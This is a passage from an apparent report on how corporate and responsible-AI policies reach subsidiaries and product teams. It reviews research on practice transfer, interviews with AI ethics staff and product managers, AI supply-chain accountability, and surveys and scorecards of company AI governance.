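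The researchers focused mainly on personality. They measured each manager's "core self-evaluations", a combination of self-esteem, belief in one's own ability, a sense of control over events, and emotional stability. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on this scale reported, on average, 0.27 standard deviations more implementation and 0.20 more internalisation. These effects are modest, and probably overstated because the managers rated both themselves and their own success in adopting the practice.

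The results on coordination matter more for corporate policy. Managers who reported written rules, standard procedures and strict enforcement also reported more implementation and internalisation. Each standard deviation of strictness was associated with 0.28 standard deviations more implementation and 0.20 more internalisation. The first result is expected, but the second goes against the common fear that strict rules produce only empty compliance. Contact with headquarters, measured by mentors, past work there, monthly visits and corporate training, had no clear direct association with either outcome. This seems at odds with the importance of trust and identification in the earlier model, although visits to headquarters can also reduce a manager's trust in it.

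Contact did seem to help confident managers. Confidence made a substantial difference to internalisation among managers who had a lot of contact, but almost none among those who had little. Kunisch and colleagues report similar patterns for practices that created value for the subsidiary and for subsidiaries in culturally distant countries. These findings are fragile, because only the interaction with cultural distance remained significant at the 5% level when the researchers put all the interactions into one statistical model. That result rests on very few distances, since the sample covers six countries.

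In its own documents, the firm classified the 24 practices as either serving governance and compliance or bringing savings or shared services. On average, managers reported about as much implementation and internalisation for the compliance practices as for the others, which might reassure a company considering safety rules. In this firm, differences between practices accounted for about 2% of the variation in implementation, while differences between country subsidiaries accounted for 27%.

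Following procedures and believing in them were only loosely related. The correlation was 0.41, so each accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other. A headquarters that measured completed procedures and assumed its subsidiaries believed in them would often be wrong.

Kunisch and colleagues also compared the subsidiary managers' ratings of how strict the rules were with ratings from people at headquarters. The two sets agreed more than chance would predict, which the researchers took as support for their measure. But the correlation was only 0.19, so people at headquarters and in the subsidiaries had rather different ideas of how firmly the company enforced its rules, and an account from headquarters alone may be misleading.

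### When local change is translation

Some researchers think that following the rule as written, the measure of success used so far, is the wrong standard for judging a subsidiary. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010), in *Made to Fit*, argue that few practices spread from one organisation to another unchanged, because a practice rarely suits a new organisation as it is. It may not fit the organisation's equipment and skills, its culture, or the interests of the people with power, and each kind of misfit leads to a different kind of change.

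Ansari and colleagues describe these changes on two dimensions. Fidelity is how closely the adapted practice resembles the earlier version in scope and meaning. Extensiveness is how fully the organisation uses it. A unit can therefore make full use of a practice in a form that headquarters would hardly recognise. The framework is theoretical, and Ansari and colleagues note that policy makers might use it to find improved versions of a practice or to suppress unwanted variation.

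*Micro-processes of Translation in the Transfer of Practices from MNE Headquarters* (Huerter O, Moon and colleagues, 2020) is a case study of a British company that sells credit information and data analysis. It draws on 47 interviews at the company and its subsidiaries in France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Brazil and the United States. In 2008 headquarters began imposing a standard system for reporting on social and environmental performance, which covered 22 indicators by 2015. Headquarters wanted the reports mainly to attract investors and manage risks to its reputation. One middle manager in each subsidiary was responsible for making the system work.

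The five managers changed it in three ways. The French manager filtered it, playing down the idea that good deeds make a company more competitive, because in France talking about them looked insincere. The Dutch manager coupled it to things that colleagues already accepted, using the data in meetings of the works council, the employees' body that Dutch law provides for. The other three repurposed it:

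- In Denmark it became a way to find savings on electricity and heating, and the manager revised how the subsidiary calculated some of the indicators.
- In Brazil it became a tool for building partnerships with public bodies.
- In the United States it became a way to talk to campaigners for online privacy, including hostile ones whom headquarters often left out of its own consultations.

Differences between countries did not explain these choices well. France and the Netherlands differed from Britain by about the same amount on this subject, but the Dutch manager found a use for the system while the French manager mostly toned it down. Huerter O and colleagues point to the managers' positions. The Dutch manager belonged to networks of people who worked on CSR reporting and could ask them what the numbers meant. The French manager had few such contacts and did what seemed least troublesome.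 A change that looks like national resistance may therefore happen because a manager has no one to ask, which a headquarters can fix fairly cheaply.

There is also evidence against local adaptation. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the adaptation of organizational practices in cross-border knowledge transfers*, analysed 122 transfers of good practice within companies. Transfers with more adaptation to local conditions ran into more difficulty, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. If that is right, a subsidiary that begins by rewriting a headquarters rule will find the rule harder to adopt.

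The questionnaire weakens this conclusion somewhat. Jensen and Szulanski's scale for adaptation includes changes that the local environment forced on the unit, but also "unnecessary modifications" and changes made against expert advice, so a high score could reflect either sensible or needless changes. Difficulty may also have caused some of the changes, since people tend to alter what isn't working. And the survey measured the transfers early in a phase that usually lasts a year and a half or more, before any benefits of a better fit had much time to appear. The finding does support the cautious approach of getting the standard version running in a unit before changing it.

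### Telling translation from evasion

A subsidiary that wants to escape a rule is likely to call its changes an adaptation to local conditions. Fidelity to the original practice isn't enough to detect this, because a subsidiary may copy a practice exactly but only ceremonially, or change it a good deal while being committed to it. *The adaptation of social responsibility reporting within a multi-national corporation*, a thesis on CSR reporting in one multinational, therefore considers implementation, internalisation, integration and fidelity together. It distinguishes proactive adaptation, ceremonial adaptation, and intentional or unintentional decoupling. Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan (2014), in *How are practices made to vary*, add that headquarters can declare beforehand which parts of a practice are mandatory and which are left to local discretion.

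These ideas suggest a practical test for telling adaptation from evasion. An investigator would first establish what the rule was for and whether the local version still catches the cases the original would have caught. The investigator would then check whether the unit changed a part that headquarters had fixed, and whether it disclosed the change, since a unit that has honestly improved a rule has little reason to hide what it did. Finally, the investigator would ask whether the change saved the unit money, time or a sale, as evasion usually does, or created extra work, as real adaptation often does.

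The central office set a condition that a nurse read the messages marked as not urgent. If the hospitals had offered trained paramedics instead, and Warsaw had told Canada, the change would have counted as translation, because someone competent would still have caught the mislabelled messages. Warsaw instead turned the condition into a recommendation, which saved the contract but removed the check, and the file in Canada still showed the original condition.

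The test depends on what changed, regardless of motive, because the change may not have been deliberate. Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in Practice Adoption*, argue that researchers have been too quick to treat differences in adoption as conscious decisions, and that people may accept or carry out a practice without reflecting much on it. The lawyers and the sales director in Warsaw may have thought of the recommendation as ordinary drafting, but the patients would be exposed whether or not the change was deliberate.

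Real cases are less clear-cut. The Danish manager's new calculations served a serious purpose, but if the resulting figures went into the group's totals, those totals combined figures calculated in different ways. Headquarters might not have noticed, because it audited the data only after they arrived. The American manager departed from a fixed part of the system, since headquarters wanted to run the consultations itself. But listening to hostile privacy campaigners seems closer to the purpose of CSR than leaving them out. This looks like disobedience in a good cause, and an investigator should record both the disobedience and the cause.

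The first step of the test also requires knowing the rule's purpose. The purpose of the condition about the nurse is known, but a principle like fairness is so vague that almost any local version of it could pass as faithful.

### What is different about AI

Some AI rules can reach a subsidiary without people there carrying them out, contrary to what all of these studies assume. When a subsidiary uses a model that runs on the group's or the supplier's own servers, the people who run those servers can build some rules into the service. They can block a category of request, limit the number of users or cut off an account. The restriction then applies to the office in Warsaw even if staff there neither implement nor internalise it. If the subsidiary instead downloads a model and runs it on a hospital's computers, the rule again depends on local staff to carry it out.

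Central control of this kind is also coarse. A filter can block dosing advice on a certain drug for every user, but it can't ensure that a hospital has a nurse on duty or that the urgency score suits its patients. The site-specific parts of a safety policy still have to travel through managers, training and contracts, and the research on ceremonial adoption applies to those parts with little change.

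A second difference is speed. Kostova considered a transfer successful when people took the practice for granted, and that takes time. In the research that Jensen and Szulanski cite, a single phase of a transfer lasts between 18 months and two years. A supplier may replace its model several times in that period. Each new version can score the same message slightly differently, so the threshold that the Warsaw engineers chose in spring may have a different effect by autumn without anyone in Poland adapting it. A subsidiary that faithfully repeats last year's procedure may therefore go wrong. A better habit to internalise would be testing again after every change, whoever made it.

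The hardest problem may be that headquarters cannot easily see how customers use an AI service. It can monitor quality management from a distance by counting defects, returns and complaints, but usage figures for an AI service might show that a customer sent four million requests without showing what the customer wanted to know. Privacy promises, encryption and the use of the customer's own computers may hide the content from the group, often for good reasons. Headquarters then has to rely on the subsidiary's account managers and engineers, who in Kostova's model may report a practice as implemented when it is not, and whose bonuses may depend on the contract. This makes it especially important that these staff have internalised the rules, but also especially hard for headquarters to check whether they have.

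Kostova and Roth's survey of 3,238 ordinary employees would need only light rewording to ask about an AI release gate, and an outside researcher could guarantee anonymity. The most useful respondents would be employees who configure systems for customers, because they see settings that the central office never sees.

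## What do people inside AI companies say happens to the principles?

Most of what outsiders know about AI principles in daily work comes from asking employees. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies concern responsible AI, the industry's name for work on making systems fair, safe, private and understandable. Employees know more about this work than they used to, and their companies have more procedures for it, but when it would delay a launch, the launch still tends to take priority.

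### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions. They kept only peer-reviewed papers with evidence from people in industry. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the papers with 27 participants on average. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion. They have some interest in finding that companies are improving and that the research matters, although much of what they report is unflattering.

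In studies from before 2023, many developers did not think that fairness or explainability was relevant to their jobs. When anyone tested for bias, it was often because one person cared or because the press had already found a problem. Later papers describe regular testing, specialist posts, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Some practitioners also have performance targets that include good documentation. Most of this evidence compares different groups of people interviewed years apart, so differences in who agreed to talk could explain part of the change. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought that people in the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

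The complaints have changed less. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing systems. More than 120 find that staff lack the necessary expertise, including staff assigned to responsible AI. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting each person's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from what remains. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to call the model fair. These people were following the policy, and an auditor would find their test results on file. More than 100 papers report that the rules and tools are too general for the product being built. These totals can't show how many companies have each problem, because the studies usually don't name the companies and several may have recruited from the same firm.

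The review says little about foreign subsidiaries. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States, reporting in one place that 130 of the 161 papers include American participants and in another that about 38% do. Western companies dominate under either figure. The papers suggest that employees in different countries would receive the same group policy differently. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often first heard of responsible AI through a company policy, while those in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark were more likely to cite European data protection law. Several studies of Asian practitioners found technical staff who were enthusiastic about progress and played down the risks, often because their companies put innovation first. A policy written in California may therefore be an office's first set of rules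 on the subject or an addition to rules it already follows.

Researchers have mostly talked to engineers, responsible-AI specialists and people who study users. Deng and colleagues want more studies of product managers, lawyers, compliance and procurement staff, and executives. Their list doesn't include the sales director or the subsidiary's engineers, who made the decisive changes in the invented Polish case. They also found few studies of generative AI, and they call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

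### Ethics staff without authority

In an early study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners how a company's structure helps or hinders responsible AI work. They found that nobody was clearly accountable for decisions and that companies chose projects haphazardly, in reaction to events.

For a later study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Most interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology or consulting companies with at least 6,000 employees, and four worked in machine learning but did not focus on responsible AI. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

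Hardly anyone in the study described open hostility from product teams, who were friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and the money. When a skewed dataset needed relabeling, the ethics staff often had no budget for it and had to persuade the product team to pay.

Teams often asked for ethics advice after they had trained a model and shortly before they meant to launch it, when the easy changes were no longer possible. An adviser who joins while a product is still an idea can suggest different data, a different purpose, or not using AI for that feature at all, but one who joins three weeks before launch mostly causes delay. Participants who had been consulted early told Ali and colleagues that it had gone well, and several wanted leaders to make early review compulsory.

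Metrics also made their work harder. Many technology companies judge teams by a "North Star" metric, a headline number such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, worked on the case for slowing some features down. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them, though the launch didn't have to meet a similar standard of proof. He never saw evidence concrete enough to show this.

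James also had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations are especially damaging to people who have no formal power and rely on knowing whom to ask. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to build support for their work one colleague at a time. One of them, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, left his company partly because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before or after a launch, with no protection if he reported it.

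The study also includes the view of Siva, a director outside the ethics teams. He said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are not a representative sample, but their companies' commitments had apparently not reached at least five of them.

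Ali and colleagues interpret these findings as decoupling and suggest that companies may have meant the ethics roles to be symbolic. The interviews with ethics staff show that the staff lacked authority, but not what the companies intended. Staff would also lack authority if executives had sincerely created a team but failed to think through what it would need. A researcher would have to interview the executives to tell these explanations apart.

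A few participants worked at companies that already required impact assessments, with committee review for sensitive uses, and they mostly liked them. The later papers in the 2026 review describe many more such procedures. Requiring assessments early should help with late consultation, but it would not stop promotions from depending on launches.

### Measuring a harm and fixing it

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, distinguished whether a company has an established review procedure from whether its products change as a result. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies. Half came from three social media companies and half from five companies that sell software to businesses.

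The procedures had often developed gradually. An ethics team would begin with an optional review and ask product teams to try it. With support from senior leaders, the review later became compulsory, alongside the existing privacy and security checks. Product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results before release, and some senior leaders read these closely enough to complain of cherry-picked data. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before launch and leave slower ones for a later version. These reviews worked as a release gate, which shows that a group-level commitment can affect a product team's release schedule.

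Ethics staff had much more control over finding a problem than over getting it fixed. Measuring a problem takes little work from the product team, but fixing it can mean dropping a feature or missing a deadline. One team had built a fairness metric into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. Every engineer running a comparison could see the metric, but could choose whether to act on it. An applied scientist who had joined a major launch three months before shipping remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

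In another launch, of a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team found the feature exciting and refused to limit it. After some argument, it accepted the more cautious advice for other parts of the system but left the disputed feature intact. An outsider could count this as a success or a failure. The review did change the launch, which is the kind of evidence required at the fourth rung of the ladder, but the product team chose which parts to change.

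Three things helped ethics staff get results, according to Ahlawat and colleagues. Legal risk helped most. One participant said that a single lawyer who declared something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Ethics staff could also present a fix as an improvement in quality, since customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts. And during a public scandal or an election, companies briefly gave them far more power than usual. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for such a period, then turned it into a broader, longer-lasting project.

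Problems that fitted none of these arguments mostly went unfixed. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk and the work would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Small groups of users also did badly, because helping them barely changed company-wide metrics. Legal pressure had drawbacks. One team had been working on how to explain AI systems to users until the company moved it to compliance, and a member felt that the team now served the business instead of the people using the products. Some fixes protected the company but harmed others. One team blocked outputs containing certain identity terms, which kept out offensive text but also left out the groups those terms describe.

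These accounts are from 2023, when ethics teams were facing layoffs, and several participants had lost their jobs, which may have made their accounts more negative. But some participants defended the arrangement that limited them. They thought that product managers should make the final decision, because only product managers could weigh fairness against cost and usefulness, and that an ethics team's job was to supply good information. That is reasonable if the product manager has to answer for the result.

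### Product managers look upwards

Product managers often don't see themselves as the people who decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), a study funded by Google, Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, about half of them product managers. Ethics staff and engineers in earlier studies had described product managers as gatekeepers, but the managers in this study felt more like guardrails, upholding whatever standards their superiors had set.

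Some people assumed that another team had taken care of ethics. Peter described a lot of bureaucracy before anything reached the market and said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Others knew of a concern but had no reason to act on it, because their promotions depended on shipping products. Smith and colleagues ask where the chain ends if engineers look to product managers and product managers look to their own bosses.

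Both accounts can be true. Ethics staff run up against product managers, who may well decide whether there is time for a bias test next week. But people above the product managers set the launch date that leaves no time, as participants in the 2023 study by Ali and colleagues also said. A group that wants its principles to reach product teams would then have to change the launch date or the bonus, not just give product managers more training.

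About 80% of survey respondents reported at least one responsible practice. The most common, at 47%, was considering data privacy and taking steps to protect it. Only 25% reported auditing generative AI tools, and 14% reported adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Inexpensive practices that one person can do alone were generally more common than those that need a team and a budget, although 43% had taken training. More than three quarters said that they or their team had trouble knowing what responsible use of generative AI meant.

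Smith and colleagues then compared these practices with what respondents said about their employers. People who reported committed leaders, AI principles or a policy on generative AI were more likely to report every practice on the list. Clear incentives were associated with most practices, but not with protecting privacy or documenting data and models. The largest odds ratio in the study, 14.44, was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing. In their summary, the researchers write that some practices became "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the result because an odds ratio doesn't compare likelihoods directly. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing (odds of 1 to 19), an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43% of people with a policy did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The estimate also rests on only about 43 respondents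 who reported such testing.

Even a smaller effect would matter to a company deciding whether to write policies. But both sides of the comparison come from the same respondents, and someone interested in responsible AI is more likely to know that a policy exists and to remember having followed it. Companies that write policies may also have more money for testing. And respondents only had to use generative AI in their everyday work to qualify, so some of the privacy protection they reported may have consisted of keeping customers' details out of a chatbot, a sensible precaution that has little to do with what the company sells.

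### Building on other people's models

A product team that uses someone else's model can also see the model's developer as responsible. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in industry, open-source projects and universities. They asked about questions common in responsible-AI guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. Participants often thought they had neither the power nor the duty to answer these questions, and that the person before or after them in the supply chain should.

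They identify modularity, an ordinary principle of good engineering, as the cause. Programmers have to divide a large system into parts so that each person needs to know how to use the other parts but not how they work inside. But answering ethical questions often requires knowledge from both sides of a boundary between parts. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) explains that a developer who takes over a finished model may not know whether its training data were biased, and a developer who supplies one may not know what customers will use it for. Each can honestly say that the question belongs to someone else. Widder compares this with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them.

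The invented Polish case shows that this can happen with little bad faith. The supplier, the subsidiary and the hospitals each hold part of the evidence, so none of them could find out alone whether the program misjudges older patients. Each could test its own part and find nothing wrong.

Contracts and technology add to the difficulty. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) write that each organisation in an algorithmic supply chain keeps control of the component it provides to the others as a service. They call the limit beyond which a company can't see what others in the chain have done the "accountability horizon". Product managers in the later study by Smith and colleagues described the same limit. One complained that he could not tell what values had gone into a model's safety training or what biases came with it. *Recourse, Repair,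 Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that few companies keep good records across the whole chain, so after an accident it can be hard to trace the failure or find who can repair it.

The same thing can happen without any outside supplier. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility among several teams or levels of one organisation dilutes accountability until no one can say who is answerable. A subsidiary that builds on its parent's model is probably in much the same position as an outside customer, but more tempted to assume that headquarters has already checked everything.

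Modularity can also help a promise reach product teams. Some ethics teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues put filters for harmful content into a central service that any product in the company could use, so they didn't have to persuade each team separately. For questions that a central filter can't settle, Widder suggests stating who has which ethical task and making it easier to share knowledge across components. In the invented group, a simple rule could require Warsaw to report every change to the urgency score and the supplier to announce every change to the model.

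### How far to trust these accounts

People chose to take part in these studies, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. People who have run into obstacles are presumably more likely to volunteer to talk about them. But many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and they may have had some of the worst stories. The most credible statements are probably those that reflect badly on the speaker, such as a product manager's admission that he trusted others to have checked.

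Ethics staff are also over-represented, and they often know little about how the final decision was made. When Ahlawat and colleagues asked participants how product teams had weighed their advice, they often admitted that they didn't know. They could describe in detail the harm they had measured and the meeting where they presented it, but other people made the decision afterwards. A product team that rejected the advice may have had a good reason that the ethics staff never heard.

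None of these interview studies compares ethics staff's and product managers' accounts of the same decision. When an ethics specialist at one company and a product manager at another give different accounts, a researcher can't tell whether they disagree about the facts or their companies differ. The evidence on subsidiaries is even thinner, because the 2024 study of ethics staff and the interviews with product managers both took place entirely in the United States. In the Swiss company that Kunisch and colleagues studied, headquarters and subsidiary managers differed widely on how strictly the company enforced the same rules. There is no obvious reason to expect more agreement about AI rules.

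Hardly any researchers have watched these decisions being made. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The 40 hours of observation in the 2023 study took place at AI ethics events, not launch meetings. A researcher could learn a great deal from a single launch by collecting the dated risk assessment, the reviewer's conditions and the subsidiary's final settings, then interviewing the person responsible for each. The company would have to agree to share those files, and it has the most reason to refuse when the settings don't match the conditions.

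## What can surveys and outside scorecards show?

Interviews can show how a review fails, but to learn how often reviews fail, researchers have to ask many companies the same questions or check them against the same list. Several organisations have now done this on a large scale. Nearly all of them treated each company as a single unit, so their results show more about which policies exist than about which product teams and subsidiaries follow them.

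### What business leaders report

The best-known figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The institute and the consulting firm McKinsey polled business leaders in several regions, excluding China, in 2024 and 2025. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%.

The 11% comes from a question about the policies' effects, with "have not implemented RAI policies" as one possible answer. A leader whose company had published a single page of principles had no reason to choose that answer. The figure therefore supports only the claim that about nine in ten of these organisations have some kind of policy.

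The same leaders also rated their organisations on a four-point maturity scale. At level 2 a company is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, so the typical company had written its policy and was still working it into its operations. A single score for a whole company can also hide a subsidiary that is much less careful than the head office.

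Leaders were fairly open about not addressing some risks they had recognised. Inaccuracy was a relevant risk for 74% of them, and 71% said they were actively reducing it. For autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44% and 29%, and for explainability, they were 36% and 23%.

The leaders' explanations differ from those of the staff in the interview studies, who mostly complained that launches took priority. Among the leaders, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle and 48% named limited resources, but only 14% named a lack of executive support. Business leaders may not be the best judges of executive support, since they may be the ones responsible for providing it.

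A quarter of respondents credited their policies with reducing AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%, and among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Companies were using more AI in 2025, so the policies may still have helped, but we can't tell from these answers.

### Confidence and practice in Australia

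Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) reports a 15-minute online survey of 418 people with significant influence over their organisation's AI strategy. Their organisations had at least 20 employees and either used AI or were introducing it. The survey ran in April and May 2025, and the Australian government's National AI Centre sponsored the work.

Of these respondents, 94% said their organisation had AI standards or guidelines. This includes outside texts such as Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and only 43% had their own standards. Fifth Quadrant then asked which of 45 specific practices their organisation had carried out. The most common was documenting how a system was developed, which 49% had done. A quarter had clearly designated roles for responsible AI, and 24% required training for the people who develop and deploy AI products. More than two thirds used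 systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance.

The average score on the index was 43 out of 100, but this is less informative than it looks because an organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. An organisation that had implemented none of the practices but planned to implement them all would score 50, which is above average.

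The comparison between confidence and practice is more useful. Fifth Quadrant reports a gap of 35 points: 58% of respondents gave their organisation at least eight out of ten for building in human control or intervention, but only 23% reported specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. However, 37% had mechanisms that let people intervene in AI decisions, which seems closer to what the confidence question asked about and makes the gap 21 points. Each respondent answered both questions, so neither gap can come from a disagreement between headquarters and a unit. People seem to rate their organisation more generously when the question is general.

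Fifth Quadrant also asked how far organisations' AI strategies extended across their divisions, a kind of question that is rare in such surveys. Among organisations already using AI, the share saying their strategy covered all divisions fell from 49% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, while the share saying it covered some divisions rose from 41% to 53%. Fifth Quadrant suggests that organisations have learned what full integration involves and become more cautious about claiming it. If so, some of the earlier answers overstated the strategy's reach. The question was about business strategy, though, and a safety rule may spread differently.

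In a follow-up, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, nearly 250 organisations assessed themselves with an online version of the index. Their average score was 44, almost the same as in the index, which Fifth Quadrant takes as a sign that the figure is fair for the whole country. The detailed results differ more. In the follow-up, 31% of organisations fell into the lowest band, compared with 17% in the index, and 21% reached the highest, compared with 12%. The figure for engaging business leaders on responsible AI was 53% in one and 28% in the other. Organisations that choose to assess themselves are probably unusual.

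Still, the follow-up suggests a weakness in monitoring after launch. While 45% of these organisations had a committee for AI risk or governance, only 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and changes in a live system's behaviour. In the invented Polish case, such a process might have caught the engineers' change to the urgency score.

### What employees admit

The workplace chapter of the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Only two in five said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know.

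That two in five can't be compared directly with the nine in ten from the AI Index. The business leaders came from different organisations and were asked about any responsible-AI policy, while the employees were asked only about generative AI at work. The gap therefore doesn't show that half of all policies never reach the staff. The employees who didn't know are better evidence. If their employers do have a policy, it has not reached even the first rung of the ladder, where people know the rule.

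The researchers then asked employees how often they had engaged in various questionable habits at work. About 48% of those who used AI said they had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. That figure includes people who answered "rarely"; about a third said they did it at least sometimes. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers think people may have under-reported such behaviour.

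How common it was depended on the employer's policy, in a surprising direction:

| What the employee said about the employer | Share reporting such uploads |
|---|---|
| It bans generative AI | 67% |
| It has a policy guiding its use | 56% |
| The employee is unsure whether a policy exists | 38% |
| It has no policy | 33% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but the table can't show that bans cause uploads. A company may have issued its ban because staff were already pasting customer records into chatbots. Companies with policies probably also use more AI, and employees who know a rule may be more likely to remember breaking it. The survey does show that many people who know of a policy still do things that such policies usually forbid.

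These acts are also private. An employee can paste a spreadsheet into a chatbot in ten seconds without anyone noticing. Selling a system to a chain of hospitals takes contracts, engineers and months of meetings, so a company has far more chances to stop that sale with a release gate than to stop the employee with a policy.

Both datasets include Australia. University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) found that 44% of employees there reported using AI in ways that violated policies and guidelines, while 94% of the decision-makers Fifth Quadrant surveyed reported having standards in place. Both figures can be accurate because the samples and questions differ, but the second alone would give a much more favorable picture of Australian workplaces.

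### Why headquarters can overstate a policy's reach

Surveying more companies would not solve this problem. The AI Company Data Initiative, a project of UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, covered almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors in *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which calls itself the world's largest study of corporate AI adoption. It finds that companies often try out AI before deciding who is responsible for it, training their staff or arranging supervision. Its 100,000 data points average about 33 per company, which is enough to compare companies but too few to show much about what happens in each company's units.

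A respondent at headquarters can give a misleading answer in good faith. If a questionnaire asks whether the organisation has done something, "yes" is truthful even if only one division out of twelve has done it. The respondent also depends on what the units report, and a unit that skips a review is unlikely to say so. Even a respondent who checks the files will usually find a list of only the systems submitted for review, so the share reviewed looks close to 100%.

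Self-interest can add to the error, because the person best placed to answer is often the one who wrote the policy. Headquarters can also underestimate how much a subsidiary does, because a subsidiary under a strict national regulator may test its systems more thoroughly than the group requires without mentioning it.

An invented example shows how much a headquarters answer can leave out. Suppose that 90% of corporate groups have a policy on reviewing AI systems before launch. Within those groups, 60% of units apply it. Within those units, half of all deployments actually go through the review. If all units are of equal size and deploy equally often, the covered share is

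0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, or 27%.

Suppose that out of 1,000 deployments, 900 take place in corporate groups with a policy, 540 of those are in units that apply it, and 270 of those go through review. Even if everyone answered truthfully, a survey of headquarters would report 90% policy coverage, although only 27% of deployments are reviewed and no single step loses more than half of them.

The result changes if units differ in size. If the units that apply the policy are small and make only 30% of their groups' deployments, coverage falls to 13.5%. If they are large and make 80%, it rises to 36%. The headquarters survey would show 90% in both cases.

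How much risk the reviews reduce also depends on which deployments they cover. A low percentage could be sensible if reviewers choose the riskiest systems, because the 270 reviews might then address most of the danger. But if the busiest teams find ways to avoid review, the 730 unreviewed deployments might include the most dangerous ones.

### Scoring companies from their own documents

Outside scorers don't have to rely on what executives say, but they need other evidence. De Laat's 2021 web search also looked for signs that the companies had carried out their principles. He concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by building and releasing software tools, and that the charge of "ethics washing" did not apply to them. A released tool shows that a company has invested in the problem, but not whether its own product teams use the tool.

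In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a much more systematic scoring of the 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the text's own wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A company got a 1 only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

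The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple signed only in July 2024 and so had less time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for advanced AI, had the six highest scores.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, 34%. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they make no models that produce either.

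One indicator is directly relevant to who decides whether a model launches. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and harm. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, partly because they had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, did not earn the point. By contrast, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

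A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have acted and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a suitable action even when the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

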